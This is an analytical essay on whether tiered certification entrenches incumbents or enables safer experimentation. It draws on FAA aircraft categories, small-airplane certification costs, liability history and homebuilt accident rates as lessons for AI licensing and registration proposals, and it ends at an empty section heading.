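# Tiered certification for AI systems: does it entrench incumbents or enable safer experimentation?

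## How aviation and AI rules sort products into tiers

Under tiered certification, the amount of safety proof a maker must provide depends on the category of the product or the maker. The United States has regulated civil aircraft this way for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines an airliner's design in detail before the aircraft can carry paying passengers, but it inspects a home-built airplane only once, when the builder has finished it. Legislators and researchers have proposed similar schemes for artificial intelligence. Many of these schemes place the heaviest duties on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and lighter duties or none on everything else.

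The disagreement is largely about competition. Incumbents, the firms already established in a market, can usually absorb the cost of a demanding approval better than new entrants can. A rule that gives incumbents a lasting advantage entrenches them, whether or not anyone intended it to. Defenders of tiers answer that a lightly regulated category lets newcomers experiment while few people are at risk. Aviation has a long record on both points, and AI companies already invoke it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that Anthropic likened its 2023 safety policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market.

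### Certification, licensing, registration and audit

People use these four words loosely, and the duties behind them cost a new firm very different amounts.

Certification is a finding that something meets a stated standard. The main example in aviation is the type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer needs one before it can produce standard-category airplanes to that design. Licensing is permission to do what the law otherwise forbids. Guha and colleagues stress its gatekeeping role, in which a government body reviews the application, deliberates, and may reject it. A company must wait for that decision before it can run a commercial nuclear reactor or sell a vaccine.

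Registration demands much less. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) defines it as a formal requirement to be known to a government agency, as when a driver registers a car. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a registry for the most advanced AI models. Developers would disclose the computing power and data behind a model, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of, but would not have to pass any test or meet any standard. An audit is an independent check on whether a firm or system meets existing requirements. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) want such checks to be possible throughout a system's life, so an audit may come long after release. The auditor reports the results, and the law determines whether a bad report has any consequences.

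The builder of a home-built airplane must meet two of these duties in turn. The builder first registers the airplane by sending the FAA a notarized affidavit, which requires no inspection. An inspector must then examine the airplane before it can get an airworthiness certificate.

A rule's official name doesn't reliably show whether it is a license. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs costs and benefits before it approves one, which makes the registration a license. Conversely, much of what people call "AI licensing" is registration or audit. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, for instance, proposed a framework that does contain a true license, but according to Guha and colleagues, a developer would get it mostly by filing information about its models, maintaining compliance programs such as risk management and testing, and submitting to audits.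 Hadfield's registry would give the government one of the powers of a licensing authority, even though developers wouldn't need approval to register. Commercial buyers would have to verify that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration.

The difference matters a good deal to a small entrant, because filling in a form costs little while waiting for a regulator who may refuse is expensive. Guha and colleagues therefore expect licensing to harm competition more than registration would, though they note that a disclosure duty can become so expensive that it works as a license or even a ban.

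### The aircraft categories, from strictest to lightest

Airliners belong to the transport category. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, which sets the procedure, and must show that the design meets the standards in Part 25. Sovero (2026), in *Aircraft Certification*, counts up to eight phases in this process. According to Dourado's *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, the safety target is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight-hours, and developing and certifying an airliner can cost billions of dollars. Each airplane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. An operator generally needs both certificates to put the aircraft into air carrier service, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes.

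Manufacturers of small airplanes must also show the FAA that a design complies before receiving a type certificate, but under a different set of standards. These standards, Part 23, cover airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a takeoff weight of up to 19,000 pounds. Owners use these airplanes mostly for recreation, training and personal travel, with limited commercial use, according to the proposed version of the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016). Since that revision took effect in 2017, Part 23 has consisted largely of performance-based rules, which state the required result and let the applicant choose the method.

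A light-sport aircraft has no type certificate. Its maker declares that it meets a consensus standard, a technical standard that a committee of industry and regulators writes and the FAA accepts. Any standards body may draft one, but the FAA says that only a committee of ASTM International, a private standards organization, currently does. The government therefore scrutinizes design mainly by reviewing the standard, and the maker vouches that each aircraft meets it. The aircraft still needs a special airworthiness certificate before it flies. The FAA created the category in 2004, and pilots use it for training and personal flying. DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025) explains that the 2025 rule dropped the old weight limit and allowed airplanes with four seats.

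The experimental amateur-built category, which dates from 1952, has the lightest requirements of the four. Amateurs must have done more than half of the aircraft's fabrication and assembly, for their own education or recreation. Most now start from a commercial kit. The FAA evaluates kits only to check that they leave enough work for the builder, not to assess whether they make safe airplanes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the certification process in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). An FAA inspector or an FAA-appointed private representative examines the finished aircraft once and reviews the builder's records. Unlike foreign authorities, the FAA does not require advance approval of the project or inspections during construction.

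The FAA instead limits where the aircraft can go and whom it can carry. In Phase I, the flight-test period, the pilot must avoid populated areas and busy airspace, and usually flies alone. The FAA recommends at least 25 hours of flight testing if the engine and propeller combination has a type certificate and 40 if it does not. The builder ends the phase by writing in the aircraft's logbook that the tests are complete, and at the time of the study no official had to read the results. Phase II has no time limit. The owner may then take passengers but may not charge them, and the aircraft needs a condition inspection every year, which a builder with the right certificate can do. This freedom has come with greater risk. The NTSB found that the fatal accident rate per flight-hour from 2001 to 2010 was about four times that of comparable aircraft.

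Aviation rules sort operations into tiers as well as products. Scheduled airlines fly under Part 121, commuter and on-demand operators under Part 135, and general aviation under Part 91. These tiers are based on the kind of service, but their effect is close to sorting by size. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, observes that most Part 135 operators have fewer than 100 employees, so in practice an airline with a thousand pilots faces stricter requirements than a company with one pilot.

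### The safety continuum

The FAA calls the principle behind this ladder the safety continuum. In its 2016 proposal, the agency explained that one level of safety may not be right for all of aviation, and that it accepts more risk and requires less proof of compliance when people use aircraft for personal transportation. The idea has a basis in the U.S. Code, under which the head of the FAA must consider an air carrier's duty to provide "the highest possible degree of safety" and must fit regulations to the differences between air transportation and other air commerce.

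Safety assurance, the evidence that a product meets a stated level of safety, should rise with public exposure. Exposure depends partly on how many people are at risk. In its final Part 23 revision, the FAA reasoned that most simple airplanes pose little risk because they hold so few people. Exposure also depends on how well those people can judge the danger. Airline passengers cannot inspect the airplane, and The Air Current remarks that they often lack the expertise to tell one kind of commercial operator from another. Someone who has spent years building an airplane in a garage can judge its danger much better. The case for requiring less assurance is weaker for the builder's passengers, and weaker still for a secondhand buyer, since the NTSB found that some builders don't write a flight manual to pass on.

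The FAA describes the continuum as a balance between an acceptable level of safety and the burden on society of achieving it, so a tier's rules can be too burdensome as well as too lax. Buyers can also move between tiers. In the 2025 light-sport rule, the FAA said it hoped to draw buyers away from experimental aircraft and toward light-sport ones, which are "higher on the safety continuum" (AIN, 2025). If the agency is right about those buyers, loosening a middle tier could make flying safer overall, provided that it doesn't draw as many people down from the tier above.

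### The AI counterparts

The nearest AI equivalent of the transport category is a license, a permission that a developer must obtain before training, using or releasing a model. The next tier down is duties scaled to size, which may be measured by the computing power that went into the model or by the company's revenue or user base. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under supervision for a limited time, with some rules relaxed or with help from the regulator. Of all the AI arrangements, it looks most like Phase I. The lowest tier is the exemption, or carve-out, which removes a class of firms, products or uses from a rule altogether. These arrangements are mostly proposals or recent laws. Hadfield found no registration regime specific to AI in the United States, though China has one for algorithms and chatbots.

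Any tiered scheme has to sort products by something a regulator can measure, and that measure can become a poor guide to risk. The FAA used to divide small airplanes partly by weight, because light airplanes were once simple. Then manufacturers began building light airplanes that were fast and complex. The FAA tightened its standards in response, and makers of simple airplanes had to meet some of the tougher requirements too. Guha and colleagues see a similar problem with using computing power as a test for AI, because smaller models keep matching what larger ones could do before.

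### Two claims and what they predict

Guha and colleagues argue that licensing AI could entrench large firms, which bear the added costs more easily. Licensing may leave the most advanced work to a few companies, and it is prone to capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Part of their evidence is a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug or biological product to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers research and development in general, so it cannot by itself show how much of the barrier comes from regulation.

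If tiered certification entrenches incumbents in aviation, we would expect fewer firms to enter the strict tier than would have entered under lighter rules. We would also expect designs in that tier to be old, because novelty brings extra approvals and delay. The committee that advised the FAA on Part 23 reported a prevailing view in industry that avoiding novel designs was the only way to reduce the business risk of certification. Finally, we would expect incumbents to have shaped the rules to suit themselves.

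The aviation record does not clearly show whether certification keeps companies out of the market or whether incumbents capture the rules. In *You Have Choices*, an article in the FAA's safety magazine, Parson recalls that in the early 1990s nobody was making new airplanes for the training and personal market. She blames product liability as well as the cost of certification, and manufacturers returned after Congress passed a liability reform in 1994, more than twenty years before the FAA rewrote Part 23. The empty market is therefore weak evidence against certification alone. The Part 23 rulemaking committee included manufacturers and trade associations, but their membership does not settle the question of capture, because the committee wanted cheaper certification, which could help an entrant as much as an incumbent.

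The rival claim is that a light tier makes experimentation safer. If so, harm should stay confined to the people who choose to experiment. A high accident rate among people who build and fly their own aircraft would not refute the claim, but deaths among bystanders or paying passengers would be strong evidence against it. Some firms that start in the light tier should also later certify products in the strict one, and technology should move the same way. If neither does, the light tier lets firms avoid the rules and does little for the safety of the public at large.

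The remaining prediction is that regulators learn from the light tier. The FAA cited the safety record of light-sport aircraft since 2004 as a reason to widen that category. Guha and colleagues note that sandboxes in financial technology have informed regulation. They think a trial of AI sandboxes before any licensing regime would let regulators and businesses find unexpected risks before broad deployment. The prediction holds if a later rule changed because of what happened in the light tier.

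Tiered certification can both entrench incumbents and enable safer experimentation, because these effects occur largely in different tiers. A costly type certificate may keep new firms out of the certified market while amateurs try new airframes and engines at their own risk. The two effects may also reinforce each other. Some people may work in a light tier because the strict tier has priced them out, and a regulator with an active experimental category may feel less pressure to make certification cheaper.

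## Certified small airplanes and why their designs changed so little

American manufacturers still sell small airplanes whose designs date from the 1950s and 1960s. Certification is one reason, along with lawsuits, fuel prices, a glut of used airplanes and a falling number of pilots. Whether a type certificate prices new firms out of the market depends on how much it costs and how many airplanes that cost is spread across.

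### The steps and the cost

GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report from the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, describes how the FAA certifies a design. A manufacturer applies to one of the FAA's certification offices. For each rule, it proposes a means of compliance, which is a detailed design standard that would satisfy the rule. To meet a rule on protecting occupants in a crash, for example, it might propose a combination of seat belts and shoulder harnesses. If the FAA accepts the standard, the manufacturer must show that its design meets it. FAA staff review the structure, engine installation and other components, and the agency issues the certificate once it finds that the design complies.

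Before the 2017 rewrite, Part 23 itself prescribed most of the design details. General Aviation News (2013) counted 1,293 sub-paragraphs. A conventional airplane could follow the rules, but a novel one needed extra approvals. If the rules had no adequate standard for an unusual feature, the FAA wrote a special condition for that design. If a design could not comply with a rule as written, the manufacturer could ask for an exemption or for a finding that other features made the airplane equally safe. Digital engine controls needed special conditions, according to *The NEW FAR 23* (Gill, 2017), a presentation by a New Zealand airworthiness official. Electric propulsion needed exemptions, the magazine Aerospace America reported.

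Flying's *Part 23*, a magazine article from before the rewrite, estimates that a company needed about $100 million to design and certify a four-seat airplane. A start-up would probably take seven to ten years to deliver its first airplane. The article doesn't separate design costs from certification costs. Any careful manufacturer would do much of the engineering and testing without a regulator, so the figure overstates what the rules alone cost.

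Certification is a fixed cost that the manufacturer pays once per design, however many airplanes it sells. If certification costs F and the company sells N airplanes, it has to recover F/N per airplane on top of the cost of building each one. In the illustrative numbers below, F is the whole $100 million. The last column adds interest, assuming that the company spends the money evenly over eight years and pays 10 percent a year, which brings the bill to about $143 million at first delivery.

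| Airplanes sold (N) | F/N, no interest | F/N, with interest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $1,430,000 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $143,000 |
| 5,000 | $20,000 | $28,600 |

The certificate costs each buyer about as much as a car if 5,000 airplanes are sold, and more than most small airplanes if only 100 are. Raising the price to recover the money also drives away some buyers, so F is spread over fewer airplanes.

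A company has to judge all this before it spends the money. Suppose it expects to make $50,000 on each airplane before certification costs. Ignoring interest, it needs 2,000 sales to break even. In 1978, American manufacturers shipped 14,398 single-engine piston airplanes, according to the magazine Aviation Safety. A newcomer with a tenth of that market would have reached 2,000 sales in about 17 months. In 2025, companies worldwide delivered 1,782 piston airplanes of all kinds, according to GAMA, the manufacturers' trade association. A newcomer with a tenth of that market would need more than 11 years. The same certification cost that was tolerable in the 1970s can therefore deter nearly everyone today, even if the rules have not changed.

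### How old the airplanes are

General aviation, which is all civil flying except the airlines, has an old fleet. *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025) reports that airplanes from 1977 through 1979 made up the largest group of active aircraft in 2023. Gill put the average age of a piston airplane at 40 years.

Those three years were the end of a boom. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation airplanes in 1978, including jets and turboprops, but only 4,266 in 1982. Shipments fell to a low of 928 in 1994, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001). By 2000 they had recovered to 2,816. GAMA's current worldwide figures total 3,230 airplanes for 2025: the 1,782 piston airplanes, 594 turboprops and 854 business jets. Even if American factories had built all of them, that would be less than a fifth of what they shipped in 1978, and the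 piston airplanes alone would be about a tenth.

The designs are old as well. Cessna's four-seat 172 Skyhawk went into production in 1956 and is still on sale, with an engine from a Lycoming family that also dates from the 1950s. David Oord, of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, told Aerospace America that new airplanes were "essentially the same aircraft that were produced in the 1960s". That is a reasonable description of the airframes, though the instruments have improved a great deal.

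The written standards were slow to change too. The FAA certified the MS.760 Paris, a small French jet, in 1958 and the Lear 23 in 1964, but Gill points out that the FAA did not add requirements for jets to Part 23 until 2012. In the meantime, as the FAA acknowledged in the 2012 rule, jet manufacturers needed numerous special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety. Companies could still build small jets, but they had to settle much of the standard case by case, and the maker of a multimillion-dollar business jet can absorb that expense far more easily than a start-up with a two-seater.

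### Grandfathering

A manufacturer can avoid most of the cost of certification by keeping an old design. If it holds a type certificate and wants to change the airplane, it applies for an amended type certificate, which approves the change without reopening the rest of the design. For light airplanes, the FAA ordinarily judges the change against the rules that applied to the original certificate, although it can require newer standards if it considers the change significant. Under this practice, called grandfathering, old products stay under old rules while new ones must meet current rules. One airplane can have parts approved under rules from different decades. When Gill gave his presentation, the typical airplane in production still had its certification basis in CAR 3, the code that came before Part 23. Part 23 dates from 1965, as Mondaq's *Comments Are In For FAA's Proposal To Amend Small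 Aircraft Certification Standards* notes.

Suppose, for illustration, that an amended certificate costs $5 million and a new one costs $100 million. Over 1,000 sales, certification adds $5,000 to the cost of each revised airplane and $100,000 to the cost of each newly designed one. The new design makes financial sense only if it is worth $95,000 more to each buyer or costs that much less to build, so a modest improvement won't justify it.

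This advantage goes only to holders of old certificates, so it entrenches incumbents against new entrants. It can also undermine the safety gains from stricter rules. When the FAA tightens Part 23, the new standard applies mainly to new designs. This raises their cost relative to airplanes that meet only the older standard, which can keep buyers in the less strictly certified airplanes.

However, grandfathering protects designs more reliably than it protects companies. Cessna had as much experience of certification as anyone, yet it abandoned plans for a new line of piston singles because of the cost of a new certificate. According to Flying, it instead bought the Columbia, an airplane that another company had already certified. Old certificates did not keep the incumbents in business either, since Cessna stopped making piston airplanes for a decade and Piper went bankrupt. Entrants can also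 enter the market more cheaply by selling equipment. Anyone may apply for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to existing airplanes, so a small firm can improve an old Cessna without certifying a competing airplane.

### What caused the collapse in sales

Certification is a poor explanation for the collapse after 1978. The airplanes that stopped selling were already certified, and their manufacturers had paid for that years before. GAO's 2001 report doesn't list certification among the causes of the slump, and the experts GAO consulted rated the purchase price of a new airplane as the largest cause. The average price of a new single-engine piston airplane rose from just over $25,000 in 1975 to nearly $112,000 in 1990, more than doubling after inflation. But most of these were familiar models, so the cost of certifying a new design can't account for much of the increase.

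The industry had also collapsed before. *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022), a Works in Progress essay on the decline, notes that shipments fell from 35,000 airplanes in 1946 to fewer than 3,000 in 1952, when veterans' subsidies for flight training shrank. Part 23 did not yet exist. *Rhetoric and Reality* (Tarry and Truitt, 1995), a study by two political scientists, reports that production fell again, from nearly 16,000 in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970.

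Manufacturers blamed product liability. Beginning in the 1960s, American courts widely adopted strict liability, which makes a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A study for GAMA found that the industry's claims and defense costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Cessna stopped selling piston singles in 1986, and its chief executive said it would start again if the legal climate improved. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) called liability "a major contributor to the virtual termination of production". Even a weak claim could be expensive to fight. AOPA's *Waypoints*, a column from the pilots' association, describes a $4.5 million suit against Cessna and several suppliers over a crash in which the pilot was drunk. The parties settled for $50,000 after four years.

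Tarry and Truitt show that the industry's best-known figure, a liability cost of $70,000 to $100,000 for every new airplane, is misleading because it divides the cost of insuring all of a company's airplanes in service by the number of new ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 airplanes in service and pays $20 million a year for insurance. If it builds 200 airplanes, the figure is $100,000 each, although nearly all the risk comes from the old ones. If it builds 5,000, the figure is about $4,000. The cost per airplane soared partly because sales had fallen, so it cannot show that liability caused the fall.

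The calculation resembles F/N, but the two costs affect a new design differently. A company can avoid the cost of a new certificate by not developing a new airplane, but it remains liable for the airplanes it sold in 1965 whatever it builds now. That liability can drain a company's cash, as it plausibly did at Piper and Cessna, but a new firm with no old airplanes in service starts without it. If liability for old airplanes had been the only obstacle, we would expect new firms to have taken over the certified market as the old ones withdrew.

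The timing also counts against liability as the first cause. About 80 percent of the drop in the industry's annual sales between 1978 and 1994 had happened by 1982. Works in Progress observes that product liability insurance was still cheap and easy to get in the early 1980s, and that premiums jumped several years later. Airplane shipments fell 76 percent between 1978 and 1982, and other expensive, fuel-hungry recreational goods saw similar declines at first. Recreational vehicle shipments fell 75 percent between 1978 and 1980, and spending on private boats fell 66 percent between 1979 and 1982.

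Tarry and Truitt report that fuel prices jumped in 1979, the prime lending rate reached 19 percent in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982. The boom had also been partly artificial, because dealers bought airplanes to resell at inflated prices and flight schools ordered more as veterans hurried to train before their benefits ended. When demand fell, thousands of nearly new airplanes were on the market. An airplane can fly for 30 years or more, so a buyer could get much the same machine for far less money. Congress then repealed an investment tax credit, which made new airplanes about 10 percent more expensive, according to an estimate in Works in Progress.

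These causes explain the early 1980s better than they explain the early 1990s. Boat sales recovered in 1985, at least for a while, but airplane shipments kept falling. This later decline fits the liability account more closely, since insurance premiums were now high and the big manufacturers were leaving small airplanes for business aircraft, which earned better margins and had professional pilots who crashed less often. But demand was also weakening. According to GAO, the number of student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 96,000 in 1994. Its experts thought that many potential customers had taken up boating, skiing or sports cars, which require much less training.

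### What the 1994 liability reform changed

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most product liability suits over an airplane with fewer than 20 seats once it is more than 18 years old. The Act is useful evidence because it changed liability but not certification. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) calculates that owners of 65 percent of general aviation aircraft immediately lost the right to recover damages from the manufacturer. One large manufacturer told GAO that it had about 80 open lawsuits, down from around 900 in the early 1980s.

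Shipments tripled between 1994 and 2000, but this restored only about 11 percent of the annual sales lost since 1978. Before the Act passed, Cessna alone was promising more than 2,000 piston airplanes a year, according to Aviation Consumer. Cessna restarted production in 1996 and had shipped about 3,000 in total when GAO reported in 2001. After inflation, the average new piston airplane cost 25 percent more in 1999 than in 1994, partly because manufacturers were building more elaborate models.

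Even that modest recovery had other causes. The economy was strong, and businesses were buying shares in jets through fractional ownership plans. State and local governments also gave Cessna free land, property tax relief, subsidized training and $20 million in cash when it decided to return, according to Tarry and Truitt. But the Act removed only part of the burden, since manufacturers remained liable for newer airplanes. The 11 percent figure therefore doesn't measure liability's share in the decline, though it does suggest that production would have been far below its 1978 level even without lawsuits over old airplanes.

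Liability also provided some of the safety that people expect from certification. The Beech Bonanza, a certified airplane with an unusual V-shaped tail, suffered a series of fatal accidents in which the tail failed. Tarry and Truitt quote a federal investigator who recommended in 1956 that Beech redesign it. In 1958 another official complained that the strength tests had not accounted for how the tail twisted under load. That same year, an internal Beech study estimated that a conventional tail would add about $1,047 to the cost of each airplane. Beech denied that there was a defect and won every lawsuit until 1985, when a jury in Alabama found that the tail's design had caused a pilot's death. The company fixed the problem only after that case and another prominent crash. The defect had passed type certification, and the regulator's own staff had failed for more than 25 years to get it corrected.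 Many of the lawsuits that finally led to the fix would have been filed too late under the 1994 Act.

Helland and Tabarrok found an effect in the other direction. They compared airplanes of the same model just before and just after they turned 18, the age at which owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. The design had been fixed long before, so any change in accidents had to come from the people flying and maintaining the airplane. Accidents became about 13.6 percent less likely after the airplanes turned 18, according to the published estimate quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). Owners flew less, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The study is the most careful economic work on the Act, but it does not estimate how much liability reduced production or discouraged new designs.

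### How much of the blame belongs to certification

The case against certification is stronger for old designs than for low sales. Kit airplanes offer a rough comparison because their makers sold to the same pilots, who paid the same fuel prices and could have bought the same used Cessnas. Yet GAO reports that from 1989 to 1992, kits accounted for more new single-engine registrations than the traditional manufacturers did. According to Tarry and Truitt, many kits flew better than factory airplanes and gave the owner more choice of equipment. Weak demand for flying therefore can't be the whole reason that certified designs changed so little.

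The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of certification, though. Kit makers needed no type certificate, but they were also harder to sue, because customers assembled the airplanes, and they didn't have to pay for that labor. All three differences made kits cheaper, and the registration numbers don't show how much each contributed.

Events after 1994 help a little to explain why designs had changed so little. With liability reduced but certification unchanged, Cessna went back to building its old models, as grandfathering would lead us to expect. But some new companies did certify new designs. Cirrus, which had started out selling kit airplanes, certified the four-seat SR20 in 1998 with a parachute for the whole airplane, and the Columbia was certified at about the same time. Both airplanes were certified almost twenty years before the FAA rewrote the standards. The 1994 Act gave these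 newcomers little direct help, because a company's first airplane would get no protection until it was 18 years old. Their success shows that a determined entrant could get through the old process.

Flying magazine describes certification programs for light airplanes as a series of delays, bankruptcies, relocations and rescues by foreign investors. Companies that never apply are harder to count than companies that succeed. Glasair, a kit maker in Washington State, thought for years about certifying its four-person Sportsman but never applied. Its president of operations told Aerospace America that the company believed the airplane would sell well but that certification would be too onerous. This fits the entrenchment argument, which predicts that some firms with working designs and willing customers will stay in the lighter tier. However, this is only one company's account, and Glasair had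 an interest in easier rules.

The FAA accepted part of the criticism. An agency spokeswoman told Aerospace America that years of additions to the old rules had produced "a lot of expense on the manufacturing side". Two FAA-sponsored studies, in 2009 and 2013, raised concerns that the standards reflected outdated technology and made new designs slow and difficult to certify. Oord, who wanted the rules changed, still expected general aviation to develop new products more slowly than the car industry because it sells so few units.

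No one has reliably estimated what percentage of the blame belongs to certification. Tarry and Truitt report that statistical studies had limited success because the data were poor and the causes were hard to separate. They conclude that liability was neither the sole cause of the decline nor the most important one, and the evidence suggests that certification contributed even less to the loss of sales. Recession, fuel prices, high interest rates and the supply of used airplanes did most of the early damage. Certification contributed much more to the age of the designs, perhaps more than any other single cause. The shrinking market added to its effect, since $100 million is much harder to recover from sales of a few hundred airplanes than from several thousand. If this is right, cheaper certification should produce more new designs without returning sales to their 1978 level. The FAA's 2017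 rewrite of the rules is the closest thing to a test of this, because it aimed to reduce certification costs and did not change liability law.

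## Accident rates of amateur-built experimental aircraft

Amateur builders avoid the cost of a type certificate, but their aircraft crash more often than certified ones, and a larger share of those crashes are fatal. Safety researchers and builders disagree about how large the difference is, and the lack of a certificate accounts for only part of it.

### From workshop to normal flight

The 51-percent rule requires amateurs to do more than half of the work. Work by the kit factory or by hired help counts toward the other half. If the factory has already done 40 percent of the tasks, the builder can hire out less than 10 percent. Van's Aircraft, a large kit manufacturer, sells its two-seat RV-7 as a standard kit and as a "quick-build" kit, which the company says takes 35 to 40 percent less time to build. The FAA accepts both. The rule keeps factories from selling finished airplanes without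 a type certificate, but it doesn't make any particular airplane safer. A factory would probably build a better wing than most first-time builders, yet too much factory work would disqualify the airplane.

The FAA inspects an amateur-built aircraft once, when it is complete. According to the NTSB, the inspector checks that the flight controls, engine, propeller and instruments work, and that the builder has calculated the weight and balance. By then, skin or fabric covers much of the structure. Until 1990, the FAA also required an inspection before the builder covered it. Canada still required this at the time of the 2012 study. It also required builders to test whether enough fuel reached the engine in every flight attitude, which the FAA did not. In April 2011, a home-built RV-10 with about four hours of flying time caught fire over Ohio in flight because of a loose fuel line fitting. The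 pilot put out the fire and landed in a pasture. The NTSB concluded that a fuel system test before the first flight could catch leaks like this one.

Much of the safety assurance therefore has to come from the Phase I test flights, when the pilot learns how the aircraft handles at different speeds and writes a flight manual from the results. Of the 98 owner-built accident aircraft whose records the NTSB checked, 83 had a 40-hour test period. At the end of the period, the builder states in the logbook that the aircraft is controllable and has "no hazardous operating characteristics or design features". In Britain, a government test pilot had to approve the test program beforehand and accept the results afterward. The FAA had no such checks, and the NTSB thought some builders had probably never met the goals of the testing.

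### Rates by hour and by aircraft

The NTSB analyzed accident and flight-activity records for 2001 through 2010 and examined all 224 amateur-built aircraft accidents of 2011 in depth. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), a group of nearly 170,000 members that promotes amateur building, surveyed owners and builders and shared 4,923 usable responses. The NTSB also spoke with builders, kit manufacturers and FAA officials.

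For comparison, the NTSB chose single-engine piston airplanes, piston helicopters, balloons and gliders that amateurs had not built. It counted only their personal and business flights, because amateur-built aircraft can't carry paying passengers. The agency thought these limits probably made the comparison group's accident rates look too high, so the true gap could be wider than the one it reported. These are the figures for 2010:

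| | Amateur-built | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 21.17 | 9.49 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 5.27 | 1.56 | 3.4 |
| Accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 9.07 | 5.54 | 1.6 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 2.26 | 0.91 | 2.5 |

The gap was usually wider than this. From 2001 to 2010, amateur-built aircraft averaged about four times as many fatal accidents per flight hour as the comparison group, but only 2.5 to 3 times as many per aircraft.

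The two measures differ because amateur-built aircraft fly less. In 2010, about 21,300 amateur-built aircraft flew 0.9 million hours, an average of 42 hours each. The comparison group's 131,700 aircraft flew 7.7 million hours, an average of 58 hours each, or about 1.4 times as much. Accidents per hour equal accidents per aircraft divided by hours per aircraft, so multiplying the per-aircraft ratio of 2.5 (last row of the table) by 1.4 gives roughly the per-hour ratio of 3.4 (second row).

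Someone deciding whether to go up in a friend's homebuilt needs the rate per hour, while a regulator estimating how many fatal crashes another thousand homebuilts would add each year needs the rate per aircraft.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Amateur-built aircraft* (2013) found a similar gap among single-engine propeller airplanes from 1988 to 2010. On private flights, amateur-built airplanes had 4.93 accidents per 10,000 hours, against 1.45 for factory-built ones. For accidents that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 1.27 and 0.22, a ratio of more than five. Some of that gap comes from a few bad years in the early 1990s. From 1999 to 2010, the ratio was nearly three for all accidents and more than 3.5 for fatal or serious-injury accidents.

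The Australian figures for fatal and serious-injury accidents are not directly comparable with the American figures for fatal accidents alone, because serious injuries made up much of the difference. But the ATSB used a different country's accident records and flight-hour survey, so its results make it less likely that faulty record-keeping alone explains the American gap.

### Miscoded and uncounted aircraft

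In 2010, FAA administrator Randy Babbitt said that amateur-built aircraft made up 10 percent of the general aviation fleet but had 27 percent of the accidents. The NTSB put their share in 2011 at about 15 percent of all accidents and 21 percent of fatal ones.

Ron Wanttaja, a retired space systems engineer who owns a homebuilt, thinks the usual figures exaggerate the danger. In *Homebuilt Accidents*, an article in Kitplanes, a magazine for amateur builders, he points out that investigators often apply the "homebuilt" label in the NTSB's database to the wrong aircraft. In 2014, they applied it to 225 accident aircraft, but 47 of those were not American amateur-built aircraft. The 47 included factory-built light-sport airplanes, unregistered ultralights and foreign homebuilts. Investigators also missed seven real homebuilts.

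His second objection is that the FAA undercounts the fleet. More than 25,000 registered aircraft have no certification category in the registry, and Wanttaja identifies over 6,000 of them as obvious homebuilts. One is a friend's RV-6 that has flown for almost 30 years. It had a minor accident, which is counted as a homebuilt accident even though the plane isn't counted as a homebuilt. Including the missing homebuilts would make the active fleet almost 25 percent larger.

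Wanttaja also doubts the flight-hour estimates, which the FAA makes by surveying owners. According to the 2015 survey, the average homebuilt flew about 47 hours a year and the average single-engine piston airplane about 87. Most of the factory-built airplanes' hours came from business, instruction and commercial flying. He doubts that a recreational pilot who replaces a Cessna with a homebuilt RV-7 flies half as much.

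Wanttaja therefore ignores hours and calculates the percentage of each fleet that has an accident in an average year. Using the official data, he gets 1.17 percent for homebuilts and 0.81 percent for the whole fleet, a difference of about 45 percent. After he corrects the accident and fleet counts, the homebuilt figure drops to 0.90 percent, only 12 percent above the average. He expects the true figure to be between the official and corrected ones, partly because many of the uncounted homebuilts probably don't fly.

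The objection about mislabeled accidents doesn't affect the 2012 study much, because the NTSB had already checked its 2001–2010 records against original registration and airworthiness documents and removed a net 278 aircraft from the amateur-built total. The objection about hours applies only in part, because the NTSB had excluded instruction and commercial flying, which is why its comparison aircraft averaged 58 hours rather than 87. The objection about uncounted homebuilts is harder to dismiss, since the NTSB took its fleet and hour estimates from the FAA survey.

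Wanttaja's 12 percent figure also has problems. It compares homebuilts with a fleet that includes busy training airplanes, which have more chances to crash each year. He also divides the average number of accidents from 1998 through 2015 by the number of aircraft at the end of that period. Because the homebuilt fleet was growing, this understates its accident rate. And the figure covers all accidents, whereas the gap is widest for fatal ones.

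Even if he is right about the fleet and the hours, amateur-built aircraft still have a much higher rate of fatal accidents. If the amateur-built fleet in 2010 was really 25 percent larger than the FAA thought, and each aircraft flew as much as one in the comparison group, the ratio of fatal accidents per aircraft would fall from 2.5 to 2. A reasonable range for the fatal accident rate is therefore two to four times that of comparable aircraft, and the lower end requires generous assumptions.

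### What a type certificate could have prevented

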